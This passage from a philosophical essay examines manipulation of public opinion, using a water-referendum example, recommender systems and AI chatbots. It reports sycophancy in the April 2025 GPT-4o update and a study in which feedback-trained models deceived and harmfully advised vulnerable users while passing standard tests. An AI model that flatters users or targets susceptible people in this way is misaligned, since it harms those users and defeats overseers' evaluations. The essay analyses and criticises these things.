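All of this assumes that deliberation is worth protecting, but many theorists of democracy think it has little to do with how elections work. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that democracy is a method for choosing rulers, in which leaders compete for votes. Aggregative theorists treat democracy as a way of adding up people's preferences, wherever those preferences came from. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that party and group loyalties decide how people vote more than opinions on issues do, and that voters punish governments for things no government controls. Their best-known example, that shark attacks in 1916 cost Woodrow Wilson votes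 on the New Jersey coast, is disputed. They mention deliberative democracy only in a footnote, where they call it irrelevant to understanding national politics.

If they are right, the wrong of manipulation can't be that it replaced careful public reasoning, since there was little of that to replace. Daniel Gaus offers deliberative democrats a partial answer. On the Habermasian account he defends, the process must be open, inclusive and aimed at understanding, but citizens' claims need not be impartial, well considered or rational when they enter it. Loyal partisans can take part in such a process, and manipulators can still corrupt it, for example by hiding claims from the people who would dispute them.

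Several kinds of damage also count as damage under the rival theories. In January 2024 a robocall with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters and urged them to save their vote for November. Schumpeter's theory requires people to turn out and choose between the competitors, so the call attacks democracy on his account too. Aggregative theories require officials to add up preferences that people hold, and 18 million fake comments make that impossible. Equal shares of power are also valuable even if nobody uses them thoughtfully.

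Achen and Bartels' findings also make invented consensus more worrying. If people take their opinions from the groups they belong to, a manipulator needs a convincing imitation of what people like them think more than he needs arguments about water quality. A thousand fake neighbours would then matter more, and a false statistic less, than they do to deliberative democrats. All these theories also face a separate difficulty, which is whether loyalties that politicians have cultivated can be a people's own will.

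### AI as an aid to deliberation

Ordinary people can deliberate in well-run forums. Enríquez and colleagues summarise studies in which participants learned facts, moderated their views and became more willing to accept decisions they had opposed. But a citizens' assembly usually has only 50 to 200 members. Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI can do the work of facilitators, translators and note-takers for thousands of people at a small extra cost per person.

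In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of British participants wrote down their opinions on a divisive question. The system drafted a statement that the whole group might endorse, then revised it in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. In an experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, an AI suggested more considerate wordings to people arguing across party lines, which improved mutual understanding without shifting their policy views. This second result suggests that AI can improve a conversation without pushing its participants towards a conclusion.

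Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that such results would hold in real politics. Many of the experiments they review ask volunteers about norms for chatbots, where few people have much at stake. They suspect that almost any procedure would look good under those conditions, including ordinary representative government. Participants may also approve a statement because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement. And democracies probably have enough compromise proposals but too few people with an interest in accepting them.

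Their main objection is that the losing side would have less reason to accept the result than it does with a majority vote, which anyone can check. When a language model turns thousands of opinions into one statement, nobody can inspect or reproduce the steps, and people with a stake in the result have an incentive to tamper with the model. In one study that they discuss, 84 percent of participants said that a generated statement captured their view on abortion policy very well. They point to the other 16 percent and suspect that people would be more demanding if the statement had legal force. AI agents that vote on people's behalf seem worse to them, because an agent working from a survey can't give its owner the chance to change her mind by meeting someone who disagrees.

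A system built to help citizens deliberate could distort their picture of one another with no manipulator involved. Lazar and Manuali cite an analysis in which language models summarized public comments to an American agency and subtly but significantly changed the comments' meaning. Models also tend to keep what many people said and drop what few people said, and those few may be the people a policy would hurt most. Enríquez and colleagues accept this point about minorities. They add that models tend to flatter their users, and that in experiments flattery made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain while they took the flattering model to be unbiased.

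The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Lazar and Manuali want AI kept out of formal decisions but think it could improve the informal public sphere by ranking feeds according to broader social values, translating, and simplifying official language. Enríquez and colleagues accept the same limit and say their evidence shows what can work in carefully designed settings, not what already works reliably. Bernard Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, thinks the potential remains largely unrealised and that most current platforms are improved surveys. The two papers still disagree about the importance of meeting in person. Lazar and Manuali suspect that people make concessions mainly when they are face to face, while Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that well-designed online forums can do about as well.

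Neither side's proposals remove the incentive to manipulate, and a successful platform would become a target for swarms. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that platforms where people vote on short statements are harder to flood than open comment pages, but still need some way to verify that each participant is a real person. They also have to attract people who don't already follow politics. A free assistant that explains a bill makes information easier to get, but in Christiano's model the Employee struggles because she doesn't know what to ask. Random selection, as in a citizens' assembly, helps with both problems, because a swarm's personas can't volunteer and the organisers can approach people who would never have come forward. It works for a few hundred people at a time, and many of those invited decline.

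## The problem of the baseline: preferences that politics itself forms

Random selection can fill a citizens' assembly with people whom no swarm has reached. But everyone in the room will have grown up among parties, schools, newspapers and laws that shaped what they want. This is awkward for anyone who says that manipulation distorts a public's will, because it suggests the following argument:

1. To say that somebody has manipulated a public's opinion is to imply that the public would otherwise have held a different opinion, which was its own.
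2. Parties, media and laws shape opinion all the time, so whatever the public would otherwise have thought is also a product of influence.
3. One product of influence is no more the public's own than another.
4. So the public has no will of its own for a manipulator to distort.

Economists face the same puzzle with preferences they call endogenous, which are preferences that institutions helped to form and ought to respond to. It is odd to praise an institution for satisfying wants that it produced. *Endogenous preferences*, an article in *Constitutional Political Economy*, examines whether anyone can still judge policies by people's welfare when their preferences are endogenous.

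Politics clearly shapes opinion, but it is doubtful that every opinion formed by influence is equally the public's own. Nearly everything people believe about history came from someone else, yet a forged document still misleads them. We can also object to the forgery without knowing what its readers would otherwise have believed, which casts doubt on the premise that objecting to manipulation requires such a baseline.

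### Where political preferences come from

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they were sour anyway. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the term adaptive preferences for wants that shrink, without the person noticing, to fit what she can get. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to be content with less, which he thinks is compatible with autonomy. Adaptive preferences can arise without a manipulator, so even opinions formed without manipulation can be a poor guide to what people want. For example, tenants who gave up on clean water years ago may not bother to vote for it.

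The difficulty also arises for whole societies. Industrialisation changed both how people lived and what they wanted from life, so it might look like a loss by the standards of the villagers who went through it and a gain by the standards of their grandchildren in the cities.

Cass Sunstein's 1991 article "Preferences and Politics" argues that a democracy should not simply satisfy the preferences people already have. According to *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, he is criticizing an economic view of government that aims to satisfy existing preferences, as measured by what people will pay. Sunstein replies that people may vote for serious public television while watching comedies at home, and that their votes may express their considered judgement better than their viewing does. He also points to preferences that have adapted to injustice, and to habits such as addiction that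 people would rather not have.

Laws also form preferences. In its abstract, *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* (Sunstein 2017) traces people's environmental preferences to their opportunities, changing social norms and past consumption. It also mentions the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more because they already own it. In the water referendum, some residents may oppose the sale only because the city already owns the company. If a private firm had always owned it, the same residents might oppose a public takeover. Opinion before the firm's campaign would then partly result from an earlier decision about ownership.

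Zaller, a scholar of American public opinion, adds that many people have no settled opinion for a campaign to change. In his account, they answer pollsters based on whatever considerations are on their minds, most of which come from political leaders and the media. The people who follow politics most closely tend to adopt the shared view when leaders agree, and they divide along party lines when leaders disagree. Zaller saw both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War.

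The political theorist Lisa Disch thinks democrats should be less troubled that politics shapes people's preferences. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), she describes a "dilemma of democratic competence" in which researchers expect representatives to respond to preferences that citizens already have, find that those preferences depend on context, and conclude that something is wrong with citizens. Disch thinks the expectation is at fault because, in her view, leaders help to create the constituencies they speak for. Renters worried about bills and anglers worried about a river may not see that they have a common cause until someone campaigns to keep the water company public.

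In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch says that people want to control their representatives but also want them to be creative. A representative who only carried out instructions could never show voters an interest they had overlooked. Disch's test of legitimacy is therefore what she calls reflexivity, roughly whether the political system as a whole lets people challenge how leaders portray them. She doesn't require leaders to reflect a will that existed beforehand. A leader who creates a constituency with lies that its members can't check would do badly on this test, though Disch's argument gives no way to measure how badly.

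### One campaign, five baselines

Suppose that in January 40 percent of the city's voters want to sell the water company, and in June 55 percent do. Between those months, the firm sends its false messages. Nobody who supported the sale in January turns against it.

Suppose we also know three other things. In a similar city where the firm didn't campaign, support rose from 40 to 48 percent over the same months, because bills went up in both places. In a random sample of residents who were told about the messages and given a weekend of balanced briefings, 57 percent supported the sale. And a year after the vote, when everyone knew what the firm had done, 52 percent of voters still supported the sale and didn't mind how they had come to do so. Another 3 percent had supported it in June but wished they hadn't.

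| Baseline | Support for the sale | Difference from 55 percent | Majority for the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion before the influence | 40 percent | 15 points | No |
| Opinion without the influence | 48 percent | 7 points | No |
| Fully informed opinion | 57 percent | 2 points, in the other direction | Yes |
| Later endorsement | 52 percent | 3 points | Yes |
| No baseline, judging only the process | No figure | No figure | No answer |

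If we compare support in June with support in January, or with support in the other city, the firm created the majority. If we go by the briefed residents or by what voters endorsed a year later, the city would have sold anyway. Someone who judges only the process would condemn the firm for sending false messages under neighbours' names, even if support had stayed at 40 percent.

Comparing current opinion with opinion in January counts all change as distortion. Bills went up, and 8 of the 15 points of change seem to be a reasonable response to that. The choice of date is also arbitrary, because an earlier campaign may have shaped opinion in January. On a new issue, there may be no earlier opinion to compare with.

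Comparing the city with one that had no campaign, as researchers do when they use a control group, avoids some of this. But an honest campaign could also have gained 7 points, so the gain is evidence of influence but not of manipulation. The figure also depends on what else is happening in the city. Suppose the sale's opponents had also been sending lies, which reduced support by 7 points. Support would have been 48 percent without the firm's campaign and 55 percent with both campaigns or with neither, so together they left the total unchanged, though each deceived thousands of people. And there is no control city for an influence that has reached everybody for fifty years, such as a national broadcaster.

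Some scholars favour fully informed opinion as the baseline. Zaller defines elite domination as leaders getting citizens to hold opinions they would not hold if they knew the best available information and analysis. James Fishkin's deliberative polls, which survey a random sample before and after briefings and discussion, are meant to measure something close to this. This baseline lets us criticise opinions that were bad before any campaign started, but it depends on who writes the briefings. Informed people will also still differ in how much they value public ownership. In the example, the firm's lies moved the city closer to informed opinion, so on this baseline they benefited the residents.

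Relying on people's later endorsement respects their own judgement, but the most effective influence also secures that endorsement. The fox, for example, would still say that the grapes were sour. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, gives the extreme case of someone who kills everyone who disagrees with him, leaving a society whose combined values match his own. The survivors would endorse the result. A survey only about the sale would also miss people who, like Stilz in her department, got the outcome they wanted but resent how it came about.

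Judging the process alone means asking whether the campaign met the conditions of good public debate, such as sincere speakers and claims that opponents can challenge. This requires no authentic will, so it avoids the argument above by rejecting its first premise. But it doesn't show how much damage the firm did or whether the city should vote again. It also struggles with adaptive preferences, which can form without misconduct. And somebody has to choose the standards. Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that shifts a society's combined values in the actor's favour, including ethics teaching, so he needs a standard to distinguish good manipulation from bad. He argues that this standard can't come from the society's combined values, because the standard helps determine what those values are.

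Different questions can reasonably use different baselines, and these need not be opinions that nobody influenced. Whether the firm wronged anyone depends mainly on how it influenced them. Whether it changed the result depends on what would have happened without it, and a comparable city is better evidence of that than a poll from January.

### Recommenders that change their users

Computer scientists have run into the baseline problem with recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on video sites and social media. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences at a given moment as a list of numbers, and each item as another list. Multiplying the two gives the user's engagement, which is high when the item matches what the user likes. A system that maximises engagement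 over a long period can do so by finding better items, but also by changing the user's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy, without anyone programming it to do that.

Carroll and colleagues propose predicting these changes before a company releases a system. They train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose, and use it to simulate how preferences would change under a new system. Then they compare the simulated path with a "safe" one, about which they have no particular worries:

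distance = total over time of (engagement under the preferences the system produced − engagement under the safe preferences)

Both terms concern the items that the user chose under the new system. If her enjoyment of a video is now 8, but would have been only 3 had she followed the safe path, the video adds 5 to the distance. A large total means that the items suit the preferences she formed under the new system much better than those she would have formed on the safe path.

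The researchers use two safe paths. One keeps the user's initial preferences fixed, which corresponds to opinion before the influence. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, would ideally follow a user who knows about all the available content and fully controls how her own preferences develop. That is close to fully informed opinion, but no one can collect data on such a user. So they use the preferences that people would develop if the system picked items at random, which approximates having no recommender and therefore corresponds to opinion without the influence.

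In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a system trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but its choices scored −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. When they added both safe paths to the training objective, engagement fell to 5.28, and the other scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57. They call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30 percent, which a company that depends on advertising is unlikely to see as slight.

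These results show that the method can work in a simulation the researchers designed. They wrote the rules by which the simulated users' preferences changed, and chose rules under which an engagement-maximising system would benefit from changing those preferences. Real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, which the simulation leaves out.

The random recommender is not neutral either. The preferences of simulated users who saw random items also drifted, towards the region opposite the one where the engagement-maximising system pushed them. On a real platform, a random selection would reflect whatever people had uploaded, so a group that flooded the site with its videos would shift the "natural" path.

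### Eight standards, each with a cost

Carroll, Foote and colleagues later took up the general question of which preferences an AI should satisfy when it can change them, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In the standard model of an AI's decisions, actions lead from one state of the world to the next, and a fixed reward function scores each step. In their version, the person's reward function can also change, partly in response to what the AI does, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times.

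In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first scores this at −100, but one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so an AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans at least three rounds ahead. The original Bob would never want to see the theories but the converted Bob always would, so no course of action is best by the standards of both. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

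They compare eight standards that an AI could follow:

| Standard | Who judges | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views and leave the later person miserable |
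| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on improving that path, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | Often leaves the AI nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with the AI planning one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and still permits clickbait |
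| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, none of whom may do worse than without the AI | Often allows only inaction |

Four of these match baselines from the water example. Initial reward corresponds to opinion before the influence, natural shifts reward to opinion without it, and final reward to later endorsement, while privileged reward is closest to fully informed opinion. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods already involve such choices, though unstated. Training recommenders for long-term engagement resembles using real-time reward. The usual method for training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them, resembles using final reward, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

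Even the seemingly cautious option of serving a person's initial preferences can do harm. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. Shortening the AI's planning horizon removes the incentive to convert Bob, but it encourages clickbait, which attracts attention but erodes trust over time. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid it.

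ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most cautious of the eight. The AI may influence people only if every version of them would be at least as well off as without it, and it then picks a policy that no other permitted policy beats. In Bob's case, that means leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model would also fit the changing preferences of a collective, but applying ParetoUD to one could block good changes. Baum counts the campaign for women's suffrage among the good manipulations, in his broad sense of the word. ParetoUD would have forbidden it wherever the existing electorate was opposed at the start, because that electorate would have judged itself worse off.

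None of the eight standards directly evaluates the process of influence. The model represents what people prefer and what the AI does, and the researchers acknowledge that it can only indirectly express a preference about how one's preferences change. They also observe that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems welcome. Bob's numbers would fit a man who hates running until a friend drags him out once, and then wants to go every day. Most people would judge the two cases differently, though they differ only in how the influence worked and what it led to. That difference in judgment supports evaluating the process, at least as part of the answer.

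### Which feed is the baseline?

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing these questions on a real platform. In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, added posts from other accounts and reordered everything. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, independently of X, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. At the start, 76 percent of participants were using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one.

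Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Those who switched became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21. The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't change.

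Among people who began on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one moved the index by 0.017 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Whether X's algorithm shifts opinion therefore depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the chronological feed, the algorithm moved people roughly three times as much as Kalla's covert chatbot did, though the two studies measured different opinions. If the baseline is the algorithmic feed, the choice of feed made no difference. But the two results come from different people, since those on the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated and had opted out of the default. Adjusting for such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, though unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of it.

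Gauthier and colleagues' main explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Participants who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people keep following such accounts after the algorithm is turned off. Posts from conservative accounts would afterwards have been 60 percent more common in these participants' chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Their chronological feeds were therefore not a neutral baseline, because the algorithm had already influenced their choices about what to see.

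A user who keeps following those accounts may endorse the change, or the influence may simply have lasted, and the data can't distinguish the two. The experiment also had no group that left X. Experiments in which people stopped using Facebook come closer to that comparison. Stopping reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment and reported support for Trump in a 2020 one, though the second effect fell short of the researchers' own threshold.

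For someone who judges only the process, the most relevant finding is that the algorithmic feed showed 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 percent more from political activists than the chronological feed did. The difference probably made claims harder to check, but it doesn't show that the posts were misleading.

These results come from one platform, X, in the summer of 2023, a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump, and X can change its algorithm at any time. Three-quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed when the researchers first surveyed them, so nobody knows what those people would have said before the algorithm began choosing their posts, and no later experiment can recover that information.

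## Steering a population when nobody intends it

X's algorithmic feed moved some users' opinions in a conservative direction, but the experiment couldn't show whether anyone at the company wanted that. Software designed only to keep people reading could have the same effect. In the water company case, by contrast, the firm is to blame because it knew its messages were false.

Suppose instead that there is no firm. The city runs a chatbot that answers questions about the water. Residents press thumbs up or thumbs down after each answer, and every week software adjusts the chatbot to make well-liked answers more common. Parents who ask whether the water is making their children ill prefer answers that agree with their fears to answers that say the test results are normal. By the time of the referendum, the chatbot agrees with most of the parents who ask. Thousands more residents distrust the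 water, and their votes get the sale approved, though nobody at city hall wanted the sale or wrote a false sentence.

### Does manipulation need an intention?

Many philosophers would say that nobody manipulated these residents. Christiano's definition of objective manipulation requires a manipulator who intends the result or at least welcomes it. Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards that the manipulator himself accepts. On that view, a neighbour who sincerely passes on his own exaggerated fear is mistaken but doesn't manipulate anyone.

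One argument for requiring intention is that the concept covers too much without it. A drought may turn voters against a government, but it doesn't manipulate them. Another argument is that the manipulator's attitude is part of the wrong. Benn and Lazar object to manipulation because the manipulator places himself above his victim, and software that counts users' ratings has no attitude toward anyone.

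Some philosophers think manipulation doesn't require a deliberate plan. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that someone aims to get another person to do what he wants and is reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes Joan, whose extravagant presents make her neglectful relatives feel guilty. Manne thinks Joan may be manipulating them even if she doesn't consciously intend to. But Joan has a motive that explains the presents, and it is hard to find anything similar in the city's chatbot.

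On Klenk's indifference account, people can manipulate others without wanting to mislead them, if they are careless about whether their method shows people good reasons. In an essay for Cardiff University, Klenk describes being baffled to learn that students of user-experience design admire *Hooked*, a book on how to build "habit-forming products". The students presumably want to make good apps, but they are learning to choose whatever works. Klenk expects generative AI to make such unwitting manipulation more common, because someone with no bad intentions can use a system that influences people by rules nobody would endorse.

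By this standard, the city manipulated the parents, because it wanted their approval and never checked whether the answers that won it gave them good reasons. But the city wanted a thumbs up, not a vote for the sale, so the account fits the parents' approval better than it fits the referendum result. It is also unclear whose carelessness counts. Each engineer may have cared a great deal about accuracy, even though the weekly procedure took no account of it. In that case, the careless party would have to be the city as an organisation, which is possible if List and Pettit are right that organisations can have attitudes of their own.

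Other accounts look at the function of a system's behaviour. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping explains why animals still have hearts, and this requires no designer. Some orchids resemble female insects, and males pollinate them while trying to mate. The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described animal signals in general as manipulation. Likewise, the city's chatbot agrees with frightened parents because agreeing won approval in earlier rounds by playing on their fear. This answers the objection about the drought, since the drought's effect on voters doesn't explain why it happens.

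The function account still has to require a flaw in reasoning, or every catchy song would count as manipulative. It also doesn't show that anyone did wrong, since an orchid that deceives a wasp doesn't wrong it. To show that, we need to identify someone who owed the residents something, and the obvious candidate is the city, which built the system and kept it running.

### How approval turns into steering

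The process begins when a developer chooses a measure, such as thumbs up or how often people return, to stand in for something harder to measure, such as whether an answer helped. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, and a small difference in scores is enough. Suppose that 5 percent of the chatbot's answers to worried parents agree with their fears and the rest are frank. Parents approve of 60 percent of the agreeing answers and 50 percent of the frank ones. If each round of training reproduces answers in proportion to their approval, then:

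new ratio of agreeing to frank answers = old ratio × (approval of agreeing answers ÷ approval of frank answers)

The ratio grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. After ten rounds, 25 percent of answers agree with the parents, and after twenty, 67 percent.

The parents also change. After weeks of hearing that they are right to worry, they may find a frank answer harder to accept. Suppose that from the tenth round onwards they approve of only 40 percent of frank answers. The ratio then grows by a factor of 1.5 each round, and after twenty rounds 95 percent of answers agree with them instead of 67 percent.

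Finally, the changed parents supply the data for the next round. The data now show a strong preference for agreement, so the city can sincerely say it is giving people what they want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering", because the system's own objectives end up in the preferences it is supposed to serve.

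Real training is less tidy because developers combine many signals, and researchers have disagreed about why models become sycophantic (excessively agreeable or flattering). The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for replies that people rate highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies had left it unclear whether sycophancy grew because of the reward signal, the training algorithm or both. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises a mechanism much like the one above, in which training makes replies that endorse the user's view more common if they already tended to earn more reward beforehand. The paper argues that collecting more ratings can't solve the problem, because people tend to rate agreement as quality. Developers can still add signals that don't depend on what people like.

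Some evidence suggests that users change too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. After brief conversations with a sycophantic model, people were more certain they were right, less willing to resolve a quarrel, and more trusting of the model. The conversations were about personal conflicts, and the effect on political opinions could be different.

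Flattery also differs from a campaign because it pushes people further in whichever direction they already lean. Voters could become more certain of their views and harder to reconcile while the average opinion stayed the same. In the water case, the average moves only because people who trust their tap water rarely ask a chatbot about it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

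The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

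Some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four said this version had beaten its rivals because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy, which conflicts with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing.

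The version OpenAI restored was also flattering. It dated from late March, and chief executive Sam Altman said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because doing so would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. In August it made GPT-5, which was less validating, the new default.

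OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived, but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that some users "preferred GPT‑4o's conversational style and warmth". The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that about 27 percent of posts in a campaign to keep the model showed clear emotional attachment. That attachment had grown through use, so people the model had changed were influencing which model OpenAI offered. This was the last step of the process, but it happened through protests instead of training data.

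OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The company cited low use, but Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model* reports that officials had also found the potential for harm difficult to contain. The episode is good evidence that optimising for approval can produce behaviour nobody chose, but not that the April update changed public opinion, because neither of OpenAI's 2025 statements measures its effect on users' beliefs.

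### Learning whom to manipulate

Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the same kind of training in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on ratings of its replies. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

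At first the researchers made every simulated user reward bad behaviour. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging people who wanted an excuse for drug use or violence. It told customers that failed bookings had gone through, and it left out the drawbacks of harmful things users were considering. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2 percent of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful replies and behaved properly with everyone else. It still did so when the descriptions didn't identify the gameable users as gullible. On a service with 500 million users, 2 percent would be 10 million people.

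Such a model is hard to catch, because testers mostly see the good behaviour. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model began to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

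Williams and colleagues also let a model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, even when it planned to deceive the user, so anyone looking for bad intentions in that text would mostly find good ones. They caution that the text may not reflect what produces the replies.

The main limitation is that the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues reply that their result would hold even if only a small minority of real people gave such feedback. That seems plausible, since mental health professionals interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries said studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of people may be prone to delusional thinking. The researchers also expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information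 about the rater and can't tailor its replies to that person's weaknesses.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which used similar therapy, advice and political conversations, found that safety training can increase or reduce the harm, depending on how researchers design the environment. Unlike the 2024 experiments, the GPT-4o update involved real users, but the model flattered people in general rather than singling out susceptible ones.

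### Unjust positions or bad effects

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an account of injustices for which it is hard to name a culprit. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Flats near her work are too expensive, and living further out means buying a car. When she finds somewhere, the landlord wants three months' rent in advance. Sandy may end up homeless even though everyone she dealt with acted lawfully and some of them were kind.

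Young calls this structural injustice. It exists when social processes put large groups under systematic threat of domination, or deprive them of the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others wide opportunities. These processes mostly result from many people pursuing their own goals within accepted rules. Young thinks everyone who contributes to them shares a responsibility to work together to change them. This responsibility is forward-looking, and it is greater for people who have more power or benefit more from the process.

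The chatbot industry partly fits this description. Users press thumbs up, engineers run tests, and managers compare return rates, and most of them do nothing unusual. Competition makes it hard to stop, because a company that makes its chatbot franker may lose users to a more flattering rival. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen", and the memo he linked to included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. But one company controlled GPT-4o, so we don't need Young's theory to find someone answerable for that episode.

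Steering opinion also probably doesn't always create unjust positions. Sandy's complaint is that she and people like her are at other people's mercy. If a chatbot made every voter slightly overconfident, public debate would be worse, but Young's definition wouldn't cover this effect because no group would be put in a worse position than another.

The 2 percent, by contrast, get harmful advice from a product that treats everyone else well, and neither they nor the other users can see the difference. A system that reliably finds and exploits gullible people puts them in a social position, even though gullibility isn't one in itself. Christiano's Employees fit Young's account even better, since their vulnerability comes from the way society organises work.

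The relationship between users and the company may also be unjust. In April 2025 OpenAI twice changed how ChatGPT spoke to hundreds of millions of people within a single week, and users could only complain afterwards. If domination means being subject to a power that one can't check, as Pettit argues, the users were dominated whether or not any of their opinions changed. Young's account therefore better supports a complaint about who has this power than one about what people now believe.

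### When the firm finds out

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that an unintended effect, however regrettable, wrongs nobody. Young's emphasis on the future may seem to support the sceptic, since it asks people to change a process without blaming them for it. In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objects that someone who has a responsibility to act and doesn't is, after enough time, guilty of having failed to act.

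Nussbaum's point applies especially to a firm, which can often end the effect by itself. By Sunday 27 April 2025, OpenAI knew that its update flattered people. If it had left the update in place, it could no longer have called the flattery an accident, and it would have been almost as responsible as a company that had deliberately made a flattering model. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began to withdraw the update the next day, so this criticism doesn't apply to the April version.

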